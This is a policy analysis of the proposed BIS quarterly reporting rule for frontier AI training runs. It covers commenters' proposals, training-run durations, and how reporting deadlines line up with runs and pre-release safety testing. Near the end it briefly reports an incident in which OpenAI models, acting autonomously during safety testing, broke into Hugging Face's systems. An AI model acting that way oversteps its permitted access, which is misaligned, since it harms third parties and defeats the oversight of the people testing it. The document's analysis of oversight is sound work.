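Palisade Research, another AI safety group, asked for companies to forecast when they or others would develop models with dangerous abilities. It also wanted a short summary form that non-experts could understand. BIS already requests forecasts in some surveys and notes that it understands they are speculative.

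MIRI submitted a much longer list. It wanted cluster owners to report the types and numbers of their chips, their power consumption, their planned expansions and any hardware they had recently sold. Developers would have described new training techniques, their use of AI to speed up their own research, and recently departed employees, especially those who had had access to sensitive information. Both would have explained how they could shut down in an emergency and who had the authority to order it. MIRI cited a fire at a French data center where turning off the electricity took three hours because there was no universal cut-off. It hoped the questions would encourage companies to prepare.

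SIIA recommended that BIS strictly minimize the data it collected and tailor its questions narrowly to national defense. It warned that BIS might receive more information than it could use, which is a fair objection to collecting all the raw data from every test. But the Future of Life Institute proposed that companies that could not share raw data report the range and distribution of their results instead. In the example of the 100 biologists, this would reveal the ten worst results while requiring very little data.

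### Confidentiality and email

Section 705(d) of the DPA forbids officials to disclose information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks them to keep confidential. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The government may still release the information if withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey regulations, the Under Secretary for Industry and Security makes that decision.

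Those regulations protect responses to surveys and do not mention unprompted notifications. But BIS promised in its preamble to treat everything submitted under the new rule as confidential. SIIA asked whether the information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. BIS had not mentioned that act, though section 705(d) would have given the agency a strong argument for refusing such requests.

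It was less clear how BIS could share answers within the government. If a company reports that its model can help build a biological weapon, biosecurity officials need to know. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for clear criteria for passing on such reports and suggested that BIS might become a clearing house for them. MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would cover algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. BIS could share test results with trusted agencies, and would need few controls on general information that posed minimal risk.

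Several commenters worried about the security of email. The proposed rule required email only for notifications and affirmations, and BIS usually conducts its surveys on an electronic system, so developers might never have emailed their detailed answers. SIIA still considered email unsuitable for sensitive information about AI models. Encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email offers little protection against an intruder who can read the whole inbox. SIIA suggested a secure portal like the one software makers use to declare their security practices to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform, and METR wanted the emails themselves to be end-to-end encrypted.

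Even a brief notification could have helped a competitor by revealing that a company planned a very large training run or cluster within six months. The answers would have been more sensitive, because they described the defenses of all the leading American developers, and holding them would have made BIS's own systems an attractive target. MIRI accepted that much of this information needed strong protection, but argued that its sensitivity should not excuse insufficient reporting.

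### Burden and penalties

BIS estimated that complying with the rule would take all respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two and a half full-time employees. SIIA divided this by 15, the highest number of companies BIS expected, and got about 333 hours per company. It said its members' experience indicated that compliance would take considerably more time, but did not give its own estimate. With only five companies, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each. BIS did not explain how it reached its estimate.

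The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) was also concerned about the burden, while the Center for AI Policy called the cost minimal compared with that of training large models or running clusters. The Center's view is better supported. At $200 an hour, 333 hours would cost about $67,000, or 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for the computing in a run at the threshold. Ten times as many hours would still cost only about 1%. SIIA was also worried about start-ups, but the rule would have applied only to those that could afford a run or cluster of this size.

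A company that did not answer BIS's questions, or gave only totals when BIS asked for specific figures, would have faced the existing penalties for not complying with a survey. BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Willful failure to comply is a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 dates from 1992 and is about one seven-thousandth of the cost of a run at the threshold. The possible year in prison is a more serious threat, though prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was willful.

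Winston & Strawn doubted that the proposal had "significant bite", partly because it added no penalties of its own. The survey regulations punish people who receive a request and do not answer it properly, but a company that never notified BIS might never have received a request. The DPA partly fills this gap, although BIS would first have had to find out about the training run or cluster. Section 705 punishes willful failure to do what a regulation issued under it requires, which would have included sending a notification, and section 706 lets the government ask a court to order compliance.

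### What BIS could do with the answers

The proposed rule set no standards for safety or reliability, although the press release described the information as vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". Steptoe pointed out that BIS could collect data about a company's safety and security measures but could not require any. A company could have reported that its model gave substantial help with biological weapons and that its weights were poorly protected, and still have complied fully with the rule. It could then have continued training or released the model. Officials would have needed some other legal power to "prevent or halt dangerous AI development", which MIRI hoped the reports would help the government do.

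The questions might still have influenced companies. Steptoe suggested that they review their security and testing, since the answers could affect future policy. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the government might use the data to decide whether to fund the development of particular models. But the Center for AI Policy warned that companies might still rush to release models without enough testing, and argued that only required safety measures or clearer liability would change their incentives.

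### Whether BIS could check the answers

Section 702.7 included no procedure for verifying answers. BIS could demand that a company complete or clarify its answers within 14 or 7 days, but a false answer can be complete and clear. In a typical BIS survey, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. BIS could have required the same certification for these reports.

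The DPA and existing survey regulations also allow BIS to inspect records, premises and property and to take sworn testimony. An inspector could have compared a company's answers with its budgets, training logs and internal test reports. But BIS did not propose routine inspections or its own tests of the models.

Comparing the reports of developers and cluster owners would have been only a weak check. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% of its maximum speed for 90 days, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If a developer claimed to have used 10²⁷ operations on it in that time, BIS would know that something was wrong. But BIS could not detect underreporting from the cluster's size, because the machines might have been idle or doing other work.

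Some commenters wanted BIS to hear from employees directly. The Future of Life Institute, Palisade Research and IAPS proposed a channel for employees to report concerns. Palisade wanted companies to confirm that their nondisclosure agreements would not stop employees from using it. It also proposed quarterly interviews with employees chosen by BIS from several teams. The Future of Life Institute said the channel would be useful even when a company was honest, because its researchers might disagree about what a test result meant.

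The institute also proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report large sales and the buyers' identities, cloud providers would report the chips in their data centers, and developers would report the hardware they had used. BIS could then compare these reports. Later, sellers would estimate a chip's location from how long it took to answer a signal. The registry might have revealed an unreported cluster, but BIS would have needed a tip from an employee, an inspection or its own tests to discover that a company had left out a dangerous red-team result.

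## How long frontier training runs last

BIS proposed reports every three months, so what it could have learned about a training run depends on how long runs take. Training has usually taken about three months for the largest models with published figures, with an uncertain amount of work before and after.

### What to measure

When developers publish a training duration, they usually mean pre-training, which has a fairly clear beginning and end and occupies a large cluster throughout. Post-training follows, and consists of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn the raw model into a usable product. A duration can also cover the whole project, from budget approval to release, including data preparation, small trial runs and safety tests.

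Epoch AI lists 95 days of training for OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI finished that training on 8 August 2022, according to a post that its president shared and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*. The run would therefore have begun in early May. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, about ten months after training started and seven months after it ended.

### Two well-documented runs from 2024

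Meta did not publish the full length of the run that produced Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains enough detail to estimate it. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that rate, the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training would take

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁶ seconds, or 67 days.

This is a minimum, because the cluster was not always training. Meta reported that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful work, so the run could have taken up to 75 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives 30.84 million chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran) for the model, or 78 days on the full 16,384 chips. Epoch AI's figure is 89 days. Meta ran part of pre-training on only 8,192 chips, which may explain the difference, since about three weeks at half size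 would stretch 78 days to 89.

In one 54-day period of the run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware. Only three of the 466 needed much manual work. Developers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume from it after a failure. Meta also changed the training data during the run, adding more mathematics, more text in languages other than English and, toward the end, more recent web pages. Six rounds of post-training followed, each with newly collected human ratings. Meta did not say how many weeks these rounds took.

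The Chinese company DeepSeek gave more explicit figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its cluster of 2,048 H800 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, and pre-training covered 14.8 trillion. Pre-training used 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the full cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days.

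DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, so the standard estimate gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training, 3% of BIS's threshold. Post-training used 5,000 chip-hours, which the full cluster could have supplied in two and a half hours. It almost certainly took longer, since developers can run post-training on a few chips and spend days between rounds examining the results. Chip-hours are therefore a poor guide to the length of any stage except pre-training.

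### The largest runs

Epoch AI has collected training times for well over a hundred notable models. Six of those models used more than 10²⁵ operations:

| Model | Developer | Published | Operations | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 |
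| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 |

The runs all lasted about the same time, although the largest used about 30 times as many operations as the smallest. Developers seem to have spent their growing budgets on larger and faster clusters rather than longer runs. Several of the numbers are outsiders' estimates. The figure for Grok 3's operations is lower than the 4.6 × 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, but both are well above BIS's threshold.

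Smaller runs vary much more, because their length depends mainly on how many chips the developer has. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published in 2023, took 180 days to train with 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. ByteDance completed a run of about the same size in 21 days.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Grok 3 is the only model in that table from after 2024, and the leading American developers have published little about the length of their runs since then. The best recent figures come from smaller projects. LG's EXAONE 4.0, from July 2025, trained for 133 days and used 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, according to Epoch AI.

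*Apertus* (2025) describes a model trained at the Swiss national supercomputing center with 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, equivalent to 61 days on 4,096 chips. But that count leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems, and the developers estimated that a realistic run on those chips would take about 90 days once the system was set up. Dividing chip-hours by chips can therefore underestimate a run's length by about a third.

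For 2026, outsiders have to rely on general descriptions and on inferences from the finished models. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes pre-training as a "multi-month run" that one team starts and monitors while other teams improve the previous model. This description fits the earlier figures but is too vague to show whether a run lasts three months or six.

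### Are runs getting longer?

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year from 2020 to 2025. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, using the 38 models that had a known or estimated training time and were among the five largest by training computation when they came out. Repeating the fit on random resamples of the models gave a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

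The six largest runs do not show this growth. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 95 days to train. At 1.4 times a year, Grok 3 would have taken about 180 days, but it took 90. Most of the increase seems to have come before GPT-4. Epoch AI lists 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 and 64 for Google's PaLM in 2022. Six models are too few to establish that the trend has ended, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate it to 2026.

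Longer runs also explain only part of the increase in computation. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to them, but its own rates imply about a fifth. Run length grew by a factor of 1.4 a year and computation by a factor of 4.8, which are compared on a logarithmic scale because growth factors multiply.

### Why very long runs lose out

A developer that starts a two-year run commits to today's chips and methods. A competitor can wait a year, buy better chips, use better algorithms and still finish at the same time with a better model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) expressed this argument as a formula in *The longest training run*.

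Suppose a developer must finish by a deadline T and starts at time S. If chips improve at a steady annual rate g, the operations it gets for each dollar by the deadline are proportional to

e^(gS) × (T − S).

Waiting increases the first factor, because the chips are better, and reduces the second, because less time remains. The product is largest when g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length for the run is 1/g years. Better algorithms and rising budgets are further reasons to wait, and their growth rates simply add to g:

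| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

These lengths assume that the developer keeps the same chips throughout. If it can add chips during the run, it no longer has to wait for a larger budget. The best length is then 10.2 months if algorithms are improving, according to a calculation added to the article in May 2026.

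Epoch AI updated the estimate in 2025. It assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. It left out rising budgets because engineers can probably add chips during a run. The natural logarithms of the two growth rates add up to 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the best length for a run is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs kept getting 1.4 times as long each year, they would reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. A separate Epoch AI calculation used a limit of one year and put the date around 2029.

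The formula gives an upper limit on how long a run should last, and actual runs have been much shorter. One reason may be that a developer loses little by choosing a run well below the limit. With g = 1.40, a six-month run that ends on the same deadline achieves 94% as much as the ideal run, counting better algorithms as extra computation, and a three-month run achieves 67%. Starting later also lets the developer delay deciding what to train and use its chips for something else in the meantime.

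Sevilla and colleagues gave other reasons to expect shorter runs. Progress is uncertain, which makes long commitments risky, and bugs can force a developer to throw away a half-finished run. A company that rents its chips has an especially strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on many of them, although the largest runs need so much hardware that renting it at short notice may be impossible. The argument assumes a fixed deadline. A developer without competitors could continue a run for as long as the model kept improving, but frontier developers have competitors.

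### Post-training and shared base models

Until 2024, a developer could ignore post-training when estimating how much computation a model needed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used about 100 times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more computation productively in post-training, mainly to improve reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the pre-training amount, it would match that amount in eight months, so growth at that rate could not last much longer than a year.

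A developer may release a major new model without having just finished its largest training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less computation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI did not have time for a larger pre-training run of several months followed by post-training.

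Little is known about how long this newer kind of post-training lasts. The longest run in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI Five, also used reinforcement learning. It learned to play the video game Dota 2 over 296 days, ending in 2019. But it learned from scratch, so it is only a loose comparison for a language model that has already been through pre-training.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell which releases share a run. Shankar gave models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and looked for the date at which their answers got worse. He inferred that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward all came from one pre-training run, with data ending in late December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models seemed to come from a separate run that finished around late February 2026. Both conclusions are speculative, as Shankar acknowledged, because they assume that a run ends at about the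 same time as its data. Claude Opus 5 is a difficult case because Anthropic gives May 2026 as the end of its training data, but the model did no better on recent events than the earlier models.

If Shankar is right about Anthropic, models released only weeks apart can come from a single pre-training run. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists the release of Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, 24 days later. Shankar also writes that a developer may take an unfinished checkpoint of its next base model, post-train it and release it as soon as the result is better than the current model. Pre-training would then continue after customers had begun using an early version.

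Jozefiak's dates also limit how long the work after pre-training can have taken for GPT-5.6. The training data ends on 16 February 2026, and OpenAI released the models on 9 July, 143 days later. If the February date refers to pre-training, then pre-training ended on or after that date and at most 143 days before the release, considerably less than the seven months for GPT-4.

### How far ahead developers commit to a run

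BIS's proposal would have required developers to report training runs planned for the next six months, so it matters when a plan becomes firm. Little is public about this because companies announce finished models but rarely disclose when they approved the budget or set a start date.

The best account of a long preparation concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a podcast that Thompson dates to 11 April, quotes OpenAI staff as saying they had started the project "basically two years ago or so", knowing that a big new cluster was on its way. The project therefore began almost two years before the release, though OpenAI may have settled on the size of the final run much later. But a company that orders a cluster for a new model firmly intends to train one long before it can choose a starting date.

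Starting dates can also move. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pre-training of its next model. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had evidently planned to start in November, but Amodei did not say when it had chosen that month. He called six weeks a very substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

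These two cases suggest that developers know the outline of a large run well over six months ahead, but that the exact start can still change by a month or more shortly beforehand. Two companies are weak evidence for a general rule, and a run on an existing cluster could need much less preparation.

### Cases for comparison

The table lists training durations to compare with a reporting schedule. The first is calculated from BIS's two thresholds, assuming 40% utilization. Of the four actual models, only Grok 3 used more than 10²⁶ operations.

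| Case | Length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 29 days | Calculated run at both of BIS's thresholds |
| Short | 54 days | Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 |
| Typical | 90 days | Training of Grok 3 |
| Long | 180 days | Training of Falcon-180B |
| From start of training to release | about 310 days | GPT-4 |

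## What a quarterly calendar shows of a training run

In the Federal Register, BIS said a quarterly schedule would give the government timely information on the safety and security of large models, and that companies would find regular dates easier to plan for. A training run of about 90 days, the usual length for the largest models, would almost always overlap one of those dates. But a notification sent during a run may leave BIS too little time to ask about it, and many test results do not exist until the run ends.

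### The reporting cycle

Notifications would have been due on four dates a year, each covering the activities planned for the next six months. In BIS's example, a notification due on 15 April would have covered plans until 15 October. After each notification, BIS would have sent the company questions, which it would have had to answer within 30 calendar days of receiving them.

BIS set no deadline for sending the questions. It could have emailed a standard questionnaire the same day or taken months to write one. The last two columns of this table are based on an assumed delay of two weeks.

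| Notification due | Includes plans up to | BIS sends questions | Answers due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 15 July | 29 January | 28 February |
| 15 April | 15 October | 29 April | 29 May |
| 15 July | 15 January | 29 July | 28 August |
| 15 October | 15 April | 29 October | 28 November |

If a company's answers were incomplete, BIS would say so and the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, as many times as necessary. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to reply, though it could ask for more time. Suppose BIS takes a week to read each submission and a company files incomplete answers on 28 August. BIS returns them on 4 September, the company resubmits on 18 September, and BIS asks for clarification on 25 September. The last reply is due on 2 October, less than two weeks before the next notification is due.

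The duty to correct applied only to a submission that was "incomplete when filed". If a company described its plans fully on 28 August and changed them on 5 September, section 702.7 did not require it to tell BIS before the next quarterly date.

A company that had notified BIS and then had nothing more to report would have had to affirm this on each notification date for seven quarters. If its last notification was on 15 July, the first affirmation would have been due on 15 October and the seventh 21 months after the notification. It would then not have had to file anything until it had another applicable activity. A company that had never notified BIS would not have had to file affirmations, so BIS could not have distinguished a newcomer with no plans for such activity from one that was breaking the rule.

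### How late the first notice and the answers could be

For any large run, BIS would have had to wait for a first notice that the run existed, detailed answers about it, and the results of tests on the model. The first two waits would have depended mainly on how early the company decided to do the run.

The calendar works well for a company that decides on a training run more than six months before starting it. Notifications are due every three months and each covers the next six months, so the company must first declare the run at least three months before it begins, and will normally declare it twice. Even if BIS takes two weeks to send its questions, the answers are due at least about a month and a half before the run starts.

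Late decisions are harder to catch. Let L be the number of days from the decision to the start of the run, and d the number of days the run lasts. Assume that decisions fall evenly over a quarter of 91 days. The wait from the decision to the next notification date is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 91 days, while the run ends L + d days after the decision. The chance that it ends before BIS receives any notice is

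max(0, 1 − (L + d)/91).

If the company starts two weeks after deciding, L is 14. For a 60-day run the chance is 1 − 74/91, or 19%. For a 90-day run it is zero, because L + d is longer than a quarter.

The answers are due 44 days after the notification if BIS takes 14 days to send its questions and the company takes all 30 days to reply. The chance that the run ends before then is

1 − (L + d − 44)/91,

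where a result below 0 counts as 0 and one above 1 counts as 1. This gives 67% for the 60-day run and 34% for the 90-day run. The table adds some of the other run lengths from the previous section, again with L = 14.

| Length of run | Chance that it ends before any notice | Chance that it ends before answers are due |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 53% | 100% |
| 54 days | 25% | 74% |
| 60 days | 19% | 67% |
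| 90 days | 0% | 34% |
| 180 days | 0% | 0% |

BIS could have lowered the percentages in the last column, without asking anything more of companies, by sending a standard questionnaire on the day of the notification. The chance that the run ended before the answers were due would then have been 52% for a 60-day run and 19% for a 90-day run. If BIS had taken 30 days to send the questionnaire, the chances would have been 85% and 52%.

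Quarterly reporting is less suited to any purpose that requires notice before a run starts. If L is the number of days between the decision to train and the start of the run, the chance that the run starts before the first notice is 1 − L/91. If L is 14 days, that chance is 85%, however long the run lasts.

Two weeks is probably too short a value of L for most frontier runs. OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about two years before releasing it, and a company does not usually commit tens of millions of dollars to a run and start it two weeks later. If L is 60 days, a 60-day run cannot end before BIS has notice of it. The chance that it ends before the answers are due falls from 67% to 16%, and for a 90-day run that chance is zero.

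But developers do make some decisions late. MIRI pointed out that AI progresses so quickly that developers have trouble knowing everything they will do in the next six months. A developer with a cluster already running can change its plans in a day. Suppose it extends a smaller run past the threshold because the early results are good. If the extended run then has 25 days left, L is zero, d is effectively 25, and the chance that the run ends before the next notification date is 73%.

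The formulas also assume that companies don't choose their dates around the reporting calendar. MIRI worried that companies might start risky runs right after a report. A company that approved a run on 16 April would have 90 days until the next notification, enough for two weeks of preparation and a run of up to 76 days. The company would have to actually decide that late, because omitting a plan it already had on 15 April would break the rule.

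### A run approved on 20 April

Suppose a company approves a large run on 20 April, five days after a notification date. The run starts on 1 May and ends on 30 June. The company has no other applicable activity.

The developer would not have to notify BIS until 15 July, 15 days after the run ends. If BIS sends its questions two weeks later, the answers are due on 28 August, 59 days after the run ends. BIS might still learn something useful about the finished model and the security of its weights, but it could no longer ask for better protection of the training process or find an expert to follow the run in progress.

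If the company had approved the same run on 14 April, it would have had to declare it the next day. The answers would have been due on 29 May, a month before training ended. Approving the run six days earlier would have made both the first notice and the answers due three months earlier.

This makes the missing definition of a plan more important. On 15 April, the company's managers may have been almost certain they would approve the run on the 20th. If BIS had applied its unused definition of "knowledge" to plans, the company would have had to include the run in its April notification. Winston & Strawn thought companies might face a high burden to alert the government in advance. Without that definition, the company could have argued that it had no plan until it approved the run.

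### Whether a finished run had to be reported

The company in this example has finished its training run by 15 July. It is unclear whether the company would have had to report the run at all.

Section 702.7 required a notification from anyone who "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" an applicable activity. A company that finished a training run in June and planned no other would meet neither condition on 15 July. The timing clause required companies to notify BIS each quarter of activities "planned in the six months following notification", which would not include the June run.

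In the preamble, BIS described a broader requirement, under which companies would report activities "that occurred during that quarter" as well as those planned for the following six months. The four dates are labelled Q1 to Q4, so the 15 July notification is for the second quarter. The whole run took place in that quarter, so the company would have to report it under this description.

Law firms differed on whether companies would have to report past activities. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024) told clients to expect to report activities from the past quarter and plans for the next six months, and Steptoe gave the same account. Winston & Strawn described notifications of planned activities only. Dorsey & Whitney's client alert *Commerce Department Proposes Reporting Requirements for Certain Artificial Intelligence Models* (Ward, Townsend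 and Lo, 2024) said companies would report activities they were undertaking or intended to undertake. That wording would include a run in progress but not a finished one.

BIS probably intended the broader reading. It would make little sense to require notice of a run that a company may never carry out but not of one it has just completed. The rule's provision on affirmations also refers to "the quarter covered by a notification", which suggests that a notification covers a past quarter as well as the future. And the instruction to identify planned activities may have been meant to add to the general duty to notify BIS each quarter rather than limit it.

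But a preamble does not impose duties, and the only example in the rule concerns future activity. Willful violations could also have led to criminal charges, and American courts tend to read ambiguous criminal provisions in the defendant's favor. On the narrow reading, a company that already owed affirmations could have sent truthful ones on 15 April and 15 July even if it had trained a model above the threshold between those dates.

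The gap would have mattered little for the largest developers. They almost always have another run under way or planned, so they would have had to notify BIS anyway, and BIS could then have asked about any dual-use foundation model they had already developed. The gap would have mattered most for a company making its first large run, the kind of company BIS was least likely to know about. BIS could have closed the gap in the final rule by adding a few words about the previous quarter.

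The preamble and the rule also differ on how far ahead companies had to look. The six months run from the end of the quarter in the preamble and from the notification in the rule. For the notification due on 15 April, the preamble's period ends on 30 September and the rule's on 15 October, so a run planned to start on 5 October would fall only within the rule's period.

Even the broader reading goes back just one quarter. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) complained that such a snapshot would have limited use without information about a company's earlier activities and existing safeguards. A company's first notification would omit a model it had trained a year earlier. Industry worried instead that old models might stay in the reports indefinitely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), found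 the text unclear about a company's duties for a model or cluster it had already reported and was still operating, and SIIA asked BIS about the same point. For models, the best answer is that operating one is not an applicable activity, because only training counts.

### A run approved in February

Now suppose a company approves a run in February and trains the model from 1 May to 30 July. February is too late for the 15 January notification, so the company declares the run on 15 April, 16 days before it starts. BIS sends its questions on 29 April, and the answers are due on 29 May, four weeks into the 13-week run.

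This is roughly what BIS wanted from the look-ahead. With two months of training left, officials would know how the company was protecting the run and who would hold the weights. They could ask for clarification and receive it within a week.

They would not have red-team results for the finished model, because it would not yet exist. Some earlier results might be available, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that AI companies' safety policies typically called for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. But the red-teaming provision did not clearly cover tests of a partly trained model, and the company might not have done any such tests by 29 May.

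The next notification is due on 15 July, with two weeks of training left. BIS sends new questions on 29 July, the day before training ends, and the answers are due on 28 August. These could include the first results from the completed model, if the company has tested it within a month. Otherwise the company reports the results in the next round, which begins with the notification of 15 October and ends with the answers due on 28 November, 121 days after the end of training.

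Even that last step is uncertain, because testing a model is not an applicable activity and by October the company might have nothing that obliged it to notify BIS. On the broader reading, it would still have to report the run because training continued into July, in the third quarter. On the narrow reading, it would have to notify BIS only if it had another run or cluster under way or planned. Otherwise it could send an affirmation, and section 702.7 provided for questions only after a notification.

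BIS could have worked around this by holding back its questions about red-teaming until the company had done the tests, since it had no deadline for sending questions. It could have asked in May when testing would take place and in September for the results, still relying on the July notification. The proposal did not clearly forbid a second set of questions. BIS could also have sent an ordinary mandatory survey at any time. But in both cases officials would have been tracking the individual model, and the quarterly dates would have done little to determine when they asked their questions.

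Whether the public could use the model before BIS had the results depends on the release date:

- If the company tests quickly and releases the model on 20 August, the release comes eight days before the answers are due.
- If testing ends in mid-September and the release follows on 30 September, BIS gets the results on 28 November, about two months late.
- If the company releases the model 143 days after training, the longest that the work after pre-training could have taken for GPT-5.6, the release comes on 20 December. BIS then has the results about three weeks earlier.

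### Test results and release dates

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed "outcomes from red-teaming efforts" among the items developers would report. With quarterly reports, BIS would have received those outcomes before release for a model developed as slowly as GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside testers in August 2022, the month training ended and about seven months before the release. Answers due on 28 November 2022 could have included several months of testing and would have reached BIS more than three months before the release.

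Developers have since shortened the testing period. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but was now giving evaluators days, sometimes less than a week. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had days before a release instead of the weeks they used to have.

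*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published dates of outside testing, mostly from the developers' own reports. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen checked only parts of it, so individual dates may be wrong. The table compares five models from the post with the BIS calendar, assuming the rule was in force and each developer had something to notify BIS about. The fourth column gives the first deadline for answers after outside testers got access, assuming BIS took two weeks to send its questions.

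| Model | Outside access began | Released | Next answers due | Delay after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 77 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 21 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 60 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 28 November 2025 | 4 days |
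| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 | 23 days |

In all five cases, the release would have come before the answers were due. Even if BIS had sent its questions about GPT-5 sooner, on 15 July, the answers would have been due on 14 August, a week after the release. A company could have answered early, but the rule gave it no reason to.

These models are not a representative sample, since miclchen could include only those with published testing dates. Some of them may not have exceeded the threshold. Red-teaming also includes testing by a developer's own staff, who can start earlier than outside testers, and BIS could have asked for their results. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the pace of recent releases than about what BIS would have received for any one model.

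Deadlines for answers fall about 91 days apart, so a testing period of w days has a w/91 chance of containing one, as long as w is below 91. The chance is 8% for one week of testing, 23% for three weeks and 38% for five. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its deployment was between three and five weeks.

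Much longer testing can also start and finish between two deadlines. OpenAI's outside testers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, and the company launched the model on 13 May. Those ten weeks fell between the deadlines of 28 February and 29 May.

Even these percentages are generous, because a deadline early in the testing period would come before there was much to report. METR, which tested GPT-5 for three weeks, shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. The chance that a quarterly deadline falls in a given six-day period is about 7%. Sometimes there are no results to send. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken significant time.

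### Surprises during a run

Dates before a model's release can also matter. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. As an example, Axios cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, acting autonomously during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

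BIS's calendar had no special procedure for reporting incidents. A notification had to identify training runs and clusters, not incidents. If BIS's questions covered incidents, a company could have described one from mid-July in its answers due on 28 August, about six weeks later. BIS might not have learned of an incident just after those answers until 28 November. If incidents are equally likely at any time, the average wait for the next answers is about six and a half weeks, and the longest is about three months.

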